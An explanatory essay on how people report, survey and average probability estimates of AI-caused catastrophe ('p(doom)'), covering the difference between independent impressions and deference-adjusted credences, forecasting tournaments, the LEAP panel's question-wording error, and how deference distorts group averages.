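1. **Find the event, the deadline and any condition.** The list gives 50% for both Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment, and Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Irving's figure applies only if someone builds superintelligence. Christiano's is the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and he puts extinction at only about 20%.

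2. **Check that it is the person's probability at all.** Karnofsky's entry is 10–90%. In the source, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%, assuming that people develop powerful AI soon. That describes which views he finds overconfident, and he might have had a much narrower range in mind for himself.

3. **Check when they said it.** The list dates the 5–50% of Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025. The interview it comes from took place in 2011, and 2025 is when an editor looked it up.

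4. **Look for the working.** If someone's premises multiply to the figure they state, it is probably a model output. If they mention surveys or colleagues, they have probably deferred to some extent.

5. **Look for a second number.** People are sometimes more explicit in a long interview with specialists than they are on television, as Hinton was at METR.

6. **Ask who the audience was.** A number from a company's executive before a share sale, or from an organisation anxious to seem sensible, may not be what the speaker would write on the private slip.

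Even when someone shows how they reached their number, you can't always tell which kind it is. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, gave a figure of 20% in 2023. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplied together, these give more than 25%, so something else lowered his figure. He may have thought that some of those attacks would fall short of a catastrophe, or doubted his own argument, or allowed for people who disagree. Only the last of these would make his 20% an all-things-considered credence.

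When you can't tell which kind of number someone has given, it helps to calculate how much the difference could matter. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, and the people they would probably defer to put it at 2%. If the 10% is an independent impression, it needs no adjustment. If it is an average in which they gave those people half the weight, their own impression was 18%. If they gave them three-quarters, it was 34%. A reader who would draw the same conclusion from 10% and 34% needn't investigate. Otherwise, it is best to ask the person or to treat the figure as only a rough sign of concern.

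### Stating both numbers

Speakers can spare their readers most of this work in two sentences:

> I think there is about a 12% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. My own reasoning gives 20%, but the researchers I trust average about 4%, and I give their view as much weight as mine.

The statement begins with the figure the speaker believes, and gives the event and the deadline in the same sentence, because people who quote only part of it will probably quote the beginning. When there is room for only a few words, "12%, or 20% by my own lights" uses Lewis's phrase and still distinguishes the all-things-considered credence from the independent impression.

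Saying whom the speaker defers to, even roughly, helps readers. A reader who thinks the speaker trusts the wrong researchers can combine the 20% with a different group's estimate, and a reader who has already taken those researchers' views into account can leave out the 4%.

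## Asking for the numbers in surveys and tournaments

Someone who runs a survey can ask for either independent impressions or all-things-considered credences, but few organisers have specified which they want. They usually ask for "the probability" of a catastrophe and leave each respondent to decide whether to take other people's views into account. To work out which credence they collected, you need to know how they worded the question and what respondents had seen of each other's answers.

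### Questions that leave the choice to the respondent

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2022 it asked them to suppose that people build high-level machine intelligence and to estimate the chances of several outcomes, including an "extremely bad" one such as human extinction. The median estimate for that outcome was 5%. The group repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers, and the median was again 5%.

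This figure applies only if someone builds the machines, so it isn't an unconditional p(doom). The question doesn't mention other people's opinions, so a researcher could honestly answer with either an independent impression or an all-things-considered credence. Respondents answered once, without discussion, so their answers are probably closer to independent impressions. But some may have seen the 5% from an earlier survey, and a busy researcher with no strong view could have repeated it.

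In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on existential risk, asked attendees for their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nine people said 70% or more, which pulled the mean up.

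Attendees answered the survey before the summit, but some had already read memos that other attendees had written for the event. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of views, pointed them to memos by prominent holders of those views, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

The published comments suggest that respondents were reporting their own reasoning. One couldn't see how people would keep control of something far more capable than themselves, and nobody mentioned adjusting for anyone else's estimate. This is weak evidence, though, because the organisers published only a handful of comments.

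The comments also show that respondents had different events in mind. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future in which people deliberately hand over to successors who keep many human values. Deferring to the 25% figure therefore means deferring to a mixture of answers about different futures.

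### What four months of argument changed

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which they could react to each other from June to October 2022. According to the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they would work in teams on explanations to persuade others to change their views.

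The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast on their own, then discussed the questions in teams, where superforecasters and experts eventually had to answer each other. The organisers offered bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what others would say.

One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by each of three dates. These were the final medians:

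| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other, despite the rewards for persuasion. The first-stage medians therefore can't have been very different from the final ones, 0.38% and 3%, which are about eightfold apart. If the two groups had begun at those figures and given each other equal weight, they would have met at 1.7% by averaging probabilities, or 1.1% by averaging log-odds.

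Participants had spent months learning what the other side thought and why, so their final forecasts should have been all-things-considered credences. But the forecasts seem to reflect very little deference to the other side. One participant who had put the chance of extinction at 22% wrote afterwards that seeing everyone's results hardly affected their prediction.

Participants could still have deferred to other people before they wrote down their first number, because the organisers' background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. One participant suspected that people had treated Toby Ord's 10% and a similar figure from Carlsmith as the "doomer" view and hadn't wanted to go above it. Another recalled that about an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's method and put in their own numbers. But the list can't have influenced the superforecasters much,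 since their median was below 0.5%.

Many participants had barely encountered each other's judgement, so the lack of movement also doesn't show that they had weighed it and rejected it. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. A participant described teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and waits of more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Others blamed the written-comment format, or team loyalties that made people stubborn. One participant complained elsewhere that 59 questions had spread the arguments too thinly.

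A smaller study by the same institute avoided some of these problems. In it, the 22 people whose disagreement Robins drew on in 2025 searched for the questions most likely to change each other's minds. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Even if all of that movement was deference, it was slight. If participants averaged probabilities, the concerned group gave the sceptics' view a weight of 20%, and the sceptics gave the concerned group's view less than 0.1%. If they averaged log-odds, the weights were 5% and 3%. So the sceptics were far more stubborn than the concerned group under the first rule, but the two groups were about equally stubborn under the second.

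Karger and colleagues find it puzzling that forecasts moved so little in the tournament if participants were weighing the evidence carefully. They find it easier to understand if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

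That last mistake matters for anyone who defers. Suppose someone's independent impression is 20%, and they give equal weight to a group that they think says 10%, so they settle on 15%. If the group really says 1%, they should have settled on 10.5%. Their willingness to defer was fine, but they were wrong about the group's view, and a survey that collects only their final 15% can't reveal that.

Some audiences do change their estimates. Before and after a public event at Harvard in March 2026, 89 people gave their probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median rose from 50% to 70%. These people had chosen to attend and were already unusually worried. It isn't clear whether they accepted the speakers' reasons or deferred to the speakers.

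Organisers can also make revision part of the method. In a *Delphi study*, experts answer anonymously, read their peers' reasoning, and then answer again. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study of AI risks that used three such rounds in late 2025. The first round of a Delphi study should be closer to independent impressions and the last to all-things-considered credences, so organisers who publish only the last round leave out what experts thought before they read each other's reasoning.

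### Paying people to predict each other

A forecasting tournament normally pays people according to how close their forecasts came to what happened. That doesn't work for a question about 2100, and works even less well for one about extinction. In 2021, a group that included some of the people who later organised the tournament proposed *reciprocal scoring* instead. The organiser divides accurate forecasters into separate groups and pays each person for predicting another group's median forecast.

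Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, argue that scoring people on how well they predict another group's forecast can draw out their best guesses about the truth. If you expect the other group to work hard and get close to the right answer, the best way to predict their forecast is to look for the right answer yourself.

In their model, a forecaster wants to be close both to the truth and to everyone else. Let *α* be how much she cares about the truth and *π* the size of the prize for matching the others. Her best forecast is then

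(*α* × her estimate of the truth + *π* × her estimate of the others' average) / (*α* + *π*).

Each forecaster in the model has seen one unbiased clue and knows only that the others have each seen one too. She has no reason to expect their average to differ from her own estimate, so her estimate of their average is the same number, and she reports it.

People who argue about AI risk are in a different position, because they know that others disagree with them. Suppose a researcher's independent impression is 20%, and she expects the other group's median to be 2%. If she gives their view as much weight as her own, her all-things-considered credence is 11%. If she cares only about the prize, she should say 2%. If the prize matters to her nine times as much as the truth, she should say (11 + 9 × 2)/10, or 2.9%. Both answers are far below her independent impression and her all-things-considered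 credence.

The paper's answer to this problem is that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. That answer is adequate for questions about elections or oil prices, but many people who worry about AI think superforecasters are wrong about this subject in particular, whatever their record.

A forecaster with private information has a similar incentive to hold it back. In the paper's example, she has read an article in an uncommon language and suspects that nobody else will find it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for an article because anyone who finds it can pass it on, but it helps less with an argument that she finds convincing and expects most of the other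 team to reject.

Forecasters might also settle on an easy answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win only if they all give the same number, so they could all say zero, or all take 100 million from a quick search, and nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the work properly, they have to do it too. For AI risk, a list on which four of seven earlier estimates are 5% gives people an obvious number to settle on.

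In an experiment in June 2021, reciprocal scoring did about as well as paying for accuracy. The researchers asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, offered another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and entered a third in a random draw. The table gives each group's median score on the main measure of error, in standard deviations from the third group's average, with lower scores being better.

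| What the prize depended on | Median error score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Chance | −0.34 |

On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group that tried to match superforecasters did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy, but both still beat the third group.

The experiment is good evidence that people will look up the facts when someone pays them to predict well-informed forecasters. But unlike with questions about AI extinction, the participants could expect those forecasters to have looked up much the same facts, and the answers arrived within four weeks.

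The organisers of the 2022 tournament used the method more carefully. For questions about dates after 2030, they asked participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say. They scored only these predictions, so nobody had to misstate their own view to earn a better score.

The people who predicted others best also tended to give lower risks. Among superforecasters in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. If people who predict others well also predict events well, this is a reason to believe the lower numbers. But superforecasters outscored the experts by predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they knew, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Anyone who assumes that others think as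 they do will also score well if their view is common, whether or not it is true.

### The expert panel and its reporting error

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, is the one Robins used. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under different assumptions about how far AI progresses by 2030. These were the experts' medians:

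| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To get an unconditional figure, you also need to know how likely each kind of progress is. Someone who agreed with both rows, gave rapid progress a 25% chance, and treated slow progress as the only alternative would put the risk by 2050 at 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1%, or 2%.

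The institute's written summary gives no matching medians for superforecasters, so it doesn't confirm the 0.88% by 2050 that Robins used. Anyone who reuses that number should first check which scenario it applies to. The summary does show that superforecasters think AI is likely to cause serious harm. Their median probability that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050 was 70%, higher than the experts' 62%.

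The panel's answers are personal credences, but they aren't labelled as independent impressions or all-things-considered credences. It's unclear from the summary whether members saw each other's current answers, but the institute publishes the results of each survey. A member who reads them could be deferring to the rest of the panel by the ninth survey.

For another question, the institute itself mistook what its respondents had told it. In 2025 it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of rapid AI progress. But it had actually asked what percentage of the panel would *choose* that scenario in 2030. Yarrow Bouchard spotted the mistake, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separated three questions that the report had run together:

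- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. Her answer to the second question should be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. She could trust the panel fairly well and still give an answer more than one and a half times her own credence.

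The third question asks what share of the panel will choose "rapid", which is not a probability. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from a 55% chance that the candidate will win. Suppose the expert expects 86% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. The institute scores answers by their squared error, so her best answer is the average of those two shares, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, which is 35%. If the institute used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

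Under the same assumptions, an expert who understood the question and answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance. An expert who misread the question as one about the world and gave the same answer would believe the chance was 23%. Both kinds probably took part, because the scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

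The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario. The correction fixes the description but doesn't reveal what each respondent meant.

Ezra Karger, who helps run the panel, defended the original question. In 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count how the panel voted, so the institute can score the forecasts. He also gave the example of Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens, which makes his own view uninformative, but who may still accurately predict what his peers will say. Karger also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

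titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand, but thought one question couldn't separate Bob's view from everyone else's. Two people might both say there is a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid". One of them trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, while the other thinks panel members answer at random.

The Forecasting Research Institute worded a later question more clearly. In the survey for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%, and the text reports this as the probability that the panel will agree. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median forecast for the year was 2050.

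The heading above that result leaves out both the panel and the supposition. It states that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. Someone who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and wouldn't reach 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065.

### A set of questions

To avoid these confusions, titotal recommends asking people directly how likely each scenario is, and then asking separately what they expect the panel to say. Someone who wants to know how much people defer needs a third question. For extinction, the set could look like this:

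> (1) Set aside what you know about other people's opinions. Use any of their arguments that convince you, and allow for the chance that your own reasoning is wrong. What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100? (2) What do you think the median answer to question 1 will be among the other people taking this survey? (3) Now take everything you know into account, including what other people believe. What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?

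The 2022 tournament included roughly the second and third questions but not the first. Question 1 should come first because people find it hard to set aside other people's figures. For the same reason, the organiser should keep earlier estimates out of the background material until people have answered it.

Question 2 asks about other people's impressions rather than their final credences, because respondents would otherwise have to guess how much everyone else will defer to everyone else. The organiser can score answers to question 2 as soon as the survey closes and could pay for accuracy, but shouldn't pay anyone for matching the group on questions 1 and 3. The answers to question 2 are also statistically useful for combining the group's forecasts.

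If the people a respondent trusts aren't taking the survey, the respondent's answer to question 2 won't explain their answer to question 3. The organiser can also ask the respondent to name the group they had in mind and guess that group's median.

The form should also make it easy to give a very small number. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the format to sway experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested how much less. The form could also show "0.1%" as "1 in 1,000" for the respondent to confirm, which would at least catch people who didn't mean what they typed.

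People asked for two probabilities of the same event may think the two should differ. The organiser can state in the instructions that equal answers are fine, and can also give a random half of the respondents only question 3. If their answers differ noticeably from the other half's, the earlier questions are affecting the final credence.

All three questions are worth asking again after respondents discuss the subject. Suppose someone starts with an impression of 20%, expects others to say 2%, and has a final credence of 11%. If her answers after the discussion are 10%, 2% and 6%, other people's reasons have changed her impression, and she still gives their beliefs half the weight. If her answers are instead 20%, 2% and 4%, their reasons haven't changed her impression, but she has decided that the others are much better judges than she is.

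## Combining numbers that already contain one another

People who want a single figure for a group's view of AI risk usually average its members' figures. If some members have already adjusted their figures towards those of others, the average counts some people's judgement more than once. The writer who argued in 2026 that p(doom) is a dumb meme explains this *double-counting* with a jar of beans.

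Suppose people are asked to guess how many beans are in a jar. The first person writes 1,000 on a piece of paper. The second, a renowned expert on such estimates, is about to write 5,000 when he sees the 1,000, decides he is probably too high, and writes 3,000. That may well be a better guess than 5,000. But the two numbers on the paper now average 2,000, while the numbers the two people reached by looking at the jar average 3,000. The first person's guess has three-quarters of the weight in the 2,000 average, because it has all the weight in the first number and half the weight in the second.

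Averaging helps because people's errors partly cancel, but an error that one person copies from another doesn't.

### One alarmed researcher and nine calm ones

Ten researchers have thought about AI risk on their own. One has an independent impression of 50%, and the other nine have impressions of 2%. Each of the nine then hears only the first researcher's view. They consider her as good a judge as they are, so they average her figure with their own and report 26%. She has heard from nobody, so she reports 50%.

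The ten impressions average 6.8%, but the ten reports average 28.4%. Her impression has 55% of the weight in the second average instead of 10%, and each of the other nine impressions has 5%, because hers makes up all of her own report and half of everyone else's.

Each of the nine reasonably treated her as an equal, but the average gives her eleven times the weight of any of them. The best weights for independent estimates are proportional to one over the squared error. Her weight would therefore make sense if her typical error were only about 30% as large as theirs, but nobody in the group thought she was that accurate.

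Taking the median doesn't help either. The median impression is 2% and the median report is 26%.

Deference to a sceptic biases the result downwards in the same way. The table shows both cases. In the log-odds rows, the nine also averaged log-odds when they gave the first person half the weight, so they reported 12.5% instead of 26%.

| Group | Averaging rule | Impressions | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
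| One at 50%, nine at 2% | Probabilities | 6.8% | 28.4% |
| One at 50%, nine at 2% | Log-odds | 2.9% | 14.8% |
| One at 2%, nine at 50% | Probabilities | 45.2% | 23.6% |
| One at 2%, nine at 50% | Log-odds | 40.4% | 10.5% |

People can also defer in a chain. If each newcomer's figure is half their own impression and half the average of all earlier figures, the first person's impression gets 35% of the weight in an average of ten people's figures, and 11% in an average of a hundred. Anyone who published an early, widely quoted estimate of AI risk is in roughly the first person's position. Someone who averages a published list of unlabelled p(doom) values can't tell how much of the result comes from a few such people.

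### When deference leaves the average alone

Deference doesn't change the average when everyone moves towards it by the same fraction, as in the earlier example of ten researchers split between 2% and 40%. Suppose the ten researchers here all hear one another's impressions, and each moves 80% of the way to the average of 6.8%. The alarmed researcher then reports 15.4% and the others report 5.8%. The average is still 6.8% because each impression still has a tenth of the weight.

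But the closer agreement can mislead an analyst who estimates the standard error of the average from the spread of the figures. This method gives a standard error of 4.8 points for the impressions and just under 1 point for the reports, although nobody learned anything new about AI between forming the first and giving the second.

The analyst also has to combine the figures the same way the researchers did. These ten researchers adjusted their estimates on the probability scale, so the average of their probabilities did not change, but the average of their log-odds, converted back to a probability, rose from 2.9% to 6.5%.

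### How many independent people a group is worth

Clearing out deference would still leave people who read the same papers and make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number is

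*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Forty forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about two independent ones (40/20.5). Asking more forecasters with the same correlation never raises the equivalent number above 1/*ρ*, which is 2 here.

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 40 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
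| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of forty forecasts has a typical error 72% as large as a single forecaster's, compared with 16% if the errors were independent.

Someone who has already asked forty such people would do better to ask a different kind of person next. Another forty of the same kind would raise the equivalent number by about 0.02, while one equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it by 1. To get that gain, the outsider needs about a third of the total weight, but a simple average of 41 people would give them only 2.4%.

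Correlations as high as these are common. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which would make the thirteen worth 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

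These are correlations between people's forecasts, while Clemen and Winkler's analysis concerns correlations between forecasters' errors, which can be very different. Excellent forecasters agree with each other because they all track the truth, and their few remaining errors may have nothing in common. Putting the published correlations directly into the formula therefore tends to undervalue accurate groups.

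Experts' opinions can be correlated even if the experts never talk to each other. Broomell and Budescu model an expert's opinion as a weighted average of the available clues, plus random noise. If two experts see the same clues and weight them all equally, their opinions differ only because of the noise. Their correlation is then 1/(1 + *δ*), where *δ* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of what the clues contribute. When the noise and the clues contribute equal variance, the correlation is 0.5.

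Nobody can measure *ρ* for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because that would require many similar questions with known answers. The superforecasters' four forecasts for AI benchmarks were all too low, which suggests that their errors about AI progress are strongly correlated. Their errors about what powerful AI would do might be less strongly correlated than these, or more strongly.

### Experiments on copying and double-counting

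In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested whether sensible people would hide their own evidence by following others. They secretly chose one of two urns. Urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held one *a* and two *b*s. Each participant in turn looked privately at one ball from the chosen urn, then announced which urn they thought it came from.

If the first two people say A, the third should say A even after seeing a *b*, because two balls are stronger evidence than one. Everyone after the third person is in the same position. This is an information cascade, in which later announcements reveal nothing about what the speakers saw. Anderson and Holt found cascades in 41 of the 56 rounds where the early announcements were lopsided enough to start one.

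When six people in a row say A, only the first two announcements give information about the balls, provided that people with evenly balanced evidence go with their own ball. The odds on urn A are then 4 to 1, so one in five cascades that start this way is on the wrong urn. A listener who treats each announcement as a separate ball might instead put the odds at 2⁶, or 64 to 1.

Probabilities are less vulnerable than yes-or-no announcements. A third person should have a credence of 89% in urn A after seeing an *a* and 67% after seeing a *b*. They would say "A" in both cases, but a listener who heard the probability, and knew what the speaker had already heard, could work out which ball the speaker saw. Someone who hears a p(doom) figure usually doesn't know what the speaker had already heard, so they can't work out the speaker's own evidence in this way.

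Kohei Kawamura and Vasileios Vlaseros found a related problem in an experiment on committees. Each member received a private clue, and everyone also saw an expert's clue that was more reliable than any one member's. Members followed the expert so often that their votes left out much of what they collectively knew, and the loss was worst in large committees.

If fifteen committee members are each right 65% of the time, independently, a majority vote is right 89% of the time. If they all follow an expert who is right 70% of the time, the committee is right 70% of the time, however many members it has. Kawamura and Vlaseros suggested showing the expert's information to only some members. An organiser who sends every respondent the same well-known estimate before a survey does the opposite.

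Many listeners don't correct for copying, though in principle they could. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) asked people to estimate an unknown number from computer-generated signals. In one version, participants saw four independent signals, A, B, C, and D. In the other, they saw A and three messages, which gave the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D.

If A is 50 and the other three signals are 2, someone in the second version sees 50, 26, 26 and 26. Those numbers average 32, but the four signals average 14. To recover each of the other signals, the participant only has to double 26 and subtract 50. Many participants treated the messages largely as if they were independent, though most of them could do the arithmetic. Others corrected fully for the overlap. When Enke and Zimmermann drew attention to the underlying signals, people's estimates improved a great deal, which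 is a good reason for anyone who reports a p(doom) to say whose views it includes.

### Why influence sometimes helps

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people can see each other's estimates and revise their own. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Swiss police registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times, alone in a cubicle, and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between answers, some groups saw the average of everyone's estimates, others saw every estimate, and a control group saw nothing.

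Students' estimates moved closer together when they saw other people's, but their collective estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by counting the estimates above and below the truth and taking the smaller number, which is at most six in a group of twelve. Seeing other people's estimates lowered that number by about one. It still made students more confident than those who saw none.

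The choice of average made a large difference. The true number of murders was 198. The arithmetic mean of the students' first estimates was 838, because a few students guessed far too high, while the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) was 174. Across all the questions, the arithmetic mean was more accurate than an individual's first estimate only 21% of the time, compared with 77% for the geometric mean. Estimates of AI risk also range over several orders of magnitude, but they are probabilities rather than counts, and nobody can yet check which average is more accurate.

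Later work found that influence can make the group's average more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to a control condition or to networks of 40. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the average estimate reliably improved as people saw their neighbours' answers. In centralised networks, where everyone could see one prominent member, the average became more likely to worsen.

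The average improved because people who started closer to the truth tended to revise less than the others, who moved towards them. The first researcher has a 55% weight only because the other nine all happened to hear from her. That weight would be no problem if they had given it to her because they correctly recognised that she knew much more.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, give a formula that shows when influence moves a group's average. The move equals the product of three things:

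- the standard deviation of people's initial estimates
- the *coefficient of variation* of their influence, meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean
- the correlation between how much influence people have and what they initially estimated

The ten researchers' impressions have a standard deviation of 14.4 points. One researcher has 55% of the influence and the other nine have 5% each, so influence has a coefficient of variation of 1.5. The most influential researcher is also the only one with a high estimate, so the correlation between influence and estimate is 1. Multiplying these three numbers gives 21.6 points, which equals the rise in the average from 6.8% to 28.4%. The average would not have moved if all ten had equal influence, or if influence were uncorrelated with their estimates.

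Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reached a compatible conclusion in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants. Whether influence helped depended jointly on how centralised the network was and how the initial estimates were distributed.

Open conversation tends to become centralised even when nobody plans it, because some people talk more or are more persuasive. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) uses this to explain why researchers had disagreed about whether groups do better by talking or by exchanging numerical estimates. Which works better depends on who ends up with the influence. The public discussion of AI risk looks much more like a centralised network than a decentralised one, because a few famous people's estimates reach everyone.

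Influence can also make individuals more accurate on average while making the group's average estimate less accurate. Pilgrim and Becker point out that the average squared error of individuals equals the squared error of their average estimate plus the variance of their estimates. When people move closer together, the variance falls, and this can more than offset a small increase in the squared error of the average.

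If a perfect judge of the evidence would put the risk at 16%, the ten researchers' impressions have a root-mean-square error of 17 points and their reports have one of 14, so deferring made the researchers more accurate individually. But it made their average less accurate, since the average of their impressions misses by 9 points and the average of their reports by 12. Deference has this mixed effect whenever the right answer is between 14% and 17.6%. If the right answer is lower, deference makes both the individuals and the average less accurate, and if it is higher, deference improves both.

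Pilgrim and Becker also reanalysed 2,236 group estimates from six earlier sets of experiments. The spread of opinion shrank in 90% of these estimates, and individuals usually became more accurate even where the group's average did not. So the nine researchers may be right to believe 26%, but reporting that number to someone who is averaging their estimates may still harm the result.

### Collecting or recovering the impressions

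The simplest remedy is to average only independent impressions. For the ten researchers, this gives 6.8% and returns each person's weight to a tenth. An organiser can ask for impressions directly, as in the survey questions described earlier. For conversations, a commenter on *Share Impressions Before Credences* proposed a stock phrase for pausing the discussion, such as "let's both give our impressions before we update".

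Averaging impressions gives everyone equal weight, whether or not they deserve it. The nine may have had good reasons to trust the first researcher, which the average leaves out. Whoever does the averaging can account for those reasons by giving her more weight, but has to do so openly and only once. Averaging impressions also doesn't correct errors that people share because they have read the same things.

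When people have reported only their all-things-considered credences, an analyst can try to subtract the deference. If someone gives a weight *w* to another person's figure *f* and reports *r*, their impression is

(*r* − *wf*) / (1 − *w*).

For each of the nine, this is (26 − 0.5 × 50)/0.5, or 2%. But the result is very sensitive to *w*. An analyst who assumes they gave her 45% of the weight instead of 50% gets 6.4%, more than three times the correct figure. An assumed weight of 52% gives zero, and anything higher gives a negative number.

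Rounding causes a similar problem. If the nine round their 26% to 25%, the formula gives an impression of 0%, and if they round it to 30%, it gives 10%. Dividing by 1 − *w* doubles any error in the report when someone defers by half, and multiplies it by ten when they defer by 90%.

The analyst also needs to know how people averaged. If the nine averaged log-odds rather than probabilities, a report of 26% implies an impression of 11%.

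Even so, a rough correction is much better than none for estimating the group's average. With the mistaken 45%, the corrected average is 10.7%, which is much closer to 6.8% than the uncorrected 28.4% is. The individual impressions are less trustworthy. When several people have deferred to one another, the analyst can write one equation for each person and solve them together, as long as everyone has said whom they deferred to and by how much. If someone deferred completely, their figure contains no information about their own view, so the analyst should drop it.

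Asa Palley and Jack Soll (2019) developed a method that doesn't require anyone to state how much they deferred. Each person gives their own estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's. People's predictions rely more on evidence they know everybody has than their own estimates do, so the gap between the average estimate and the average prediction indicates how much the shared evidence affects the group's average estimate. The simplest version, which Palley and Soll call *minimal pivoting*, moves the average estimate away from the average prediction by the size of that gap.

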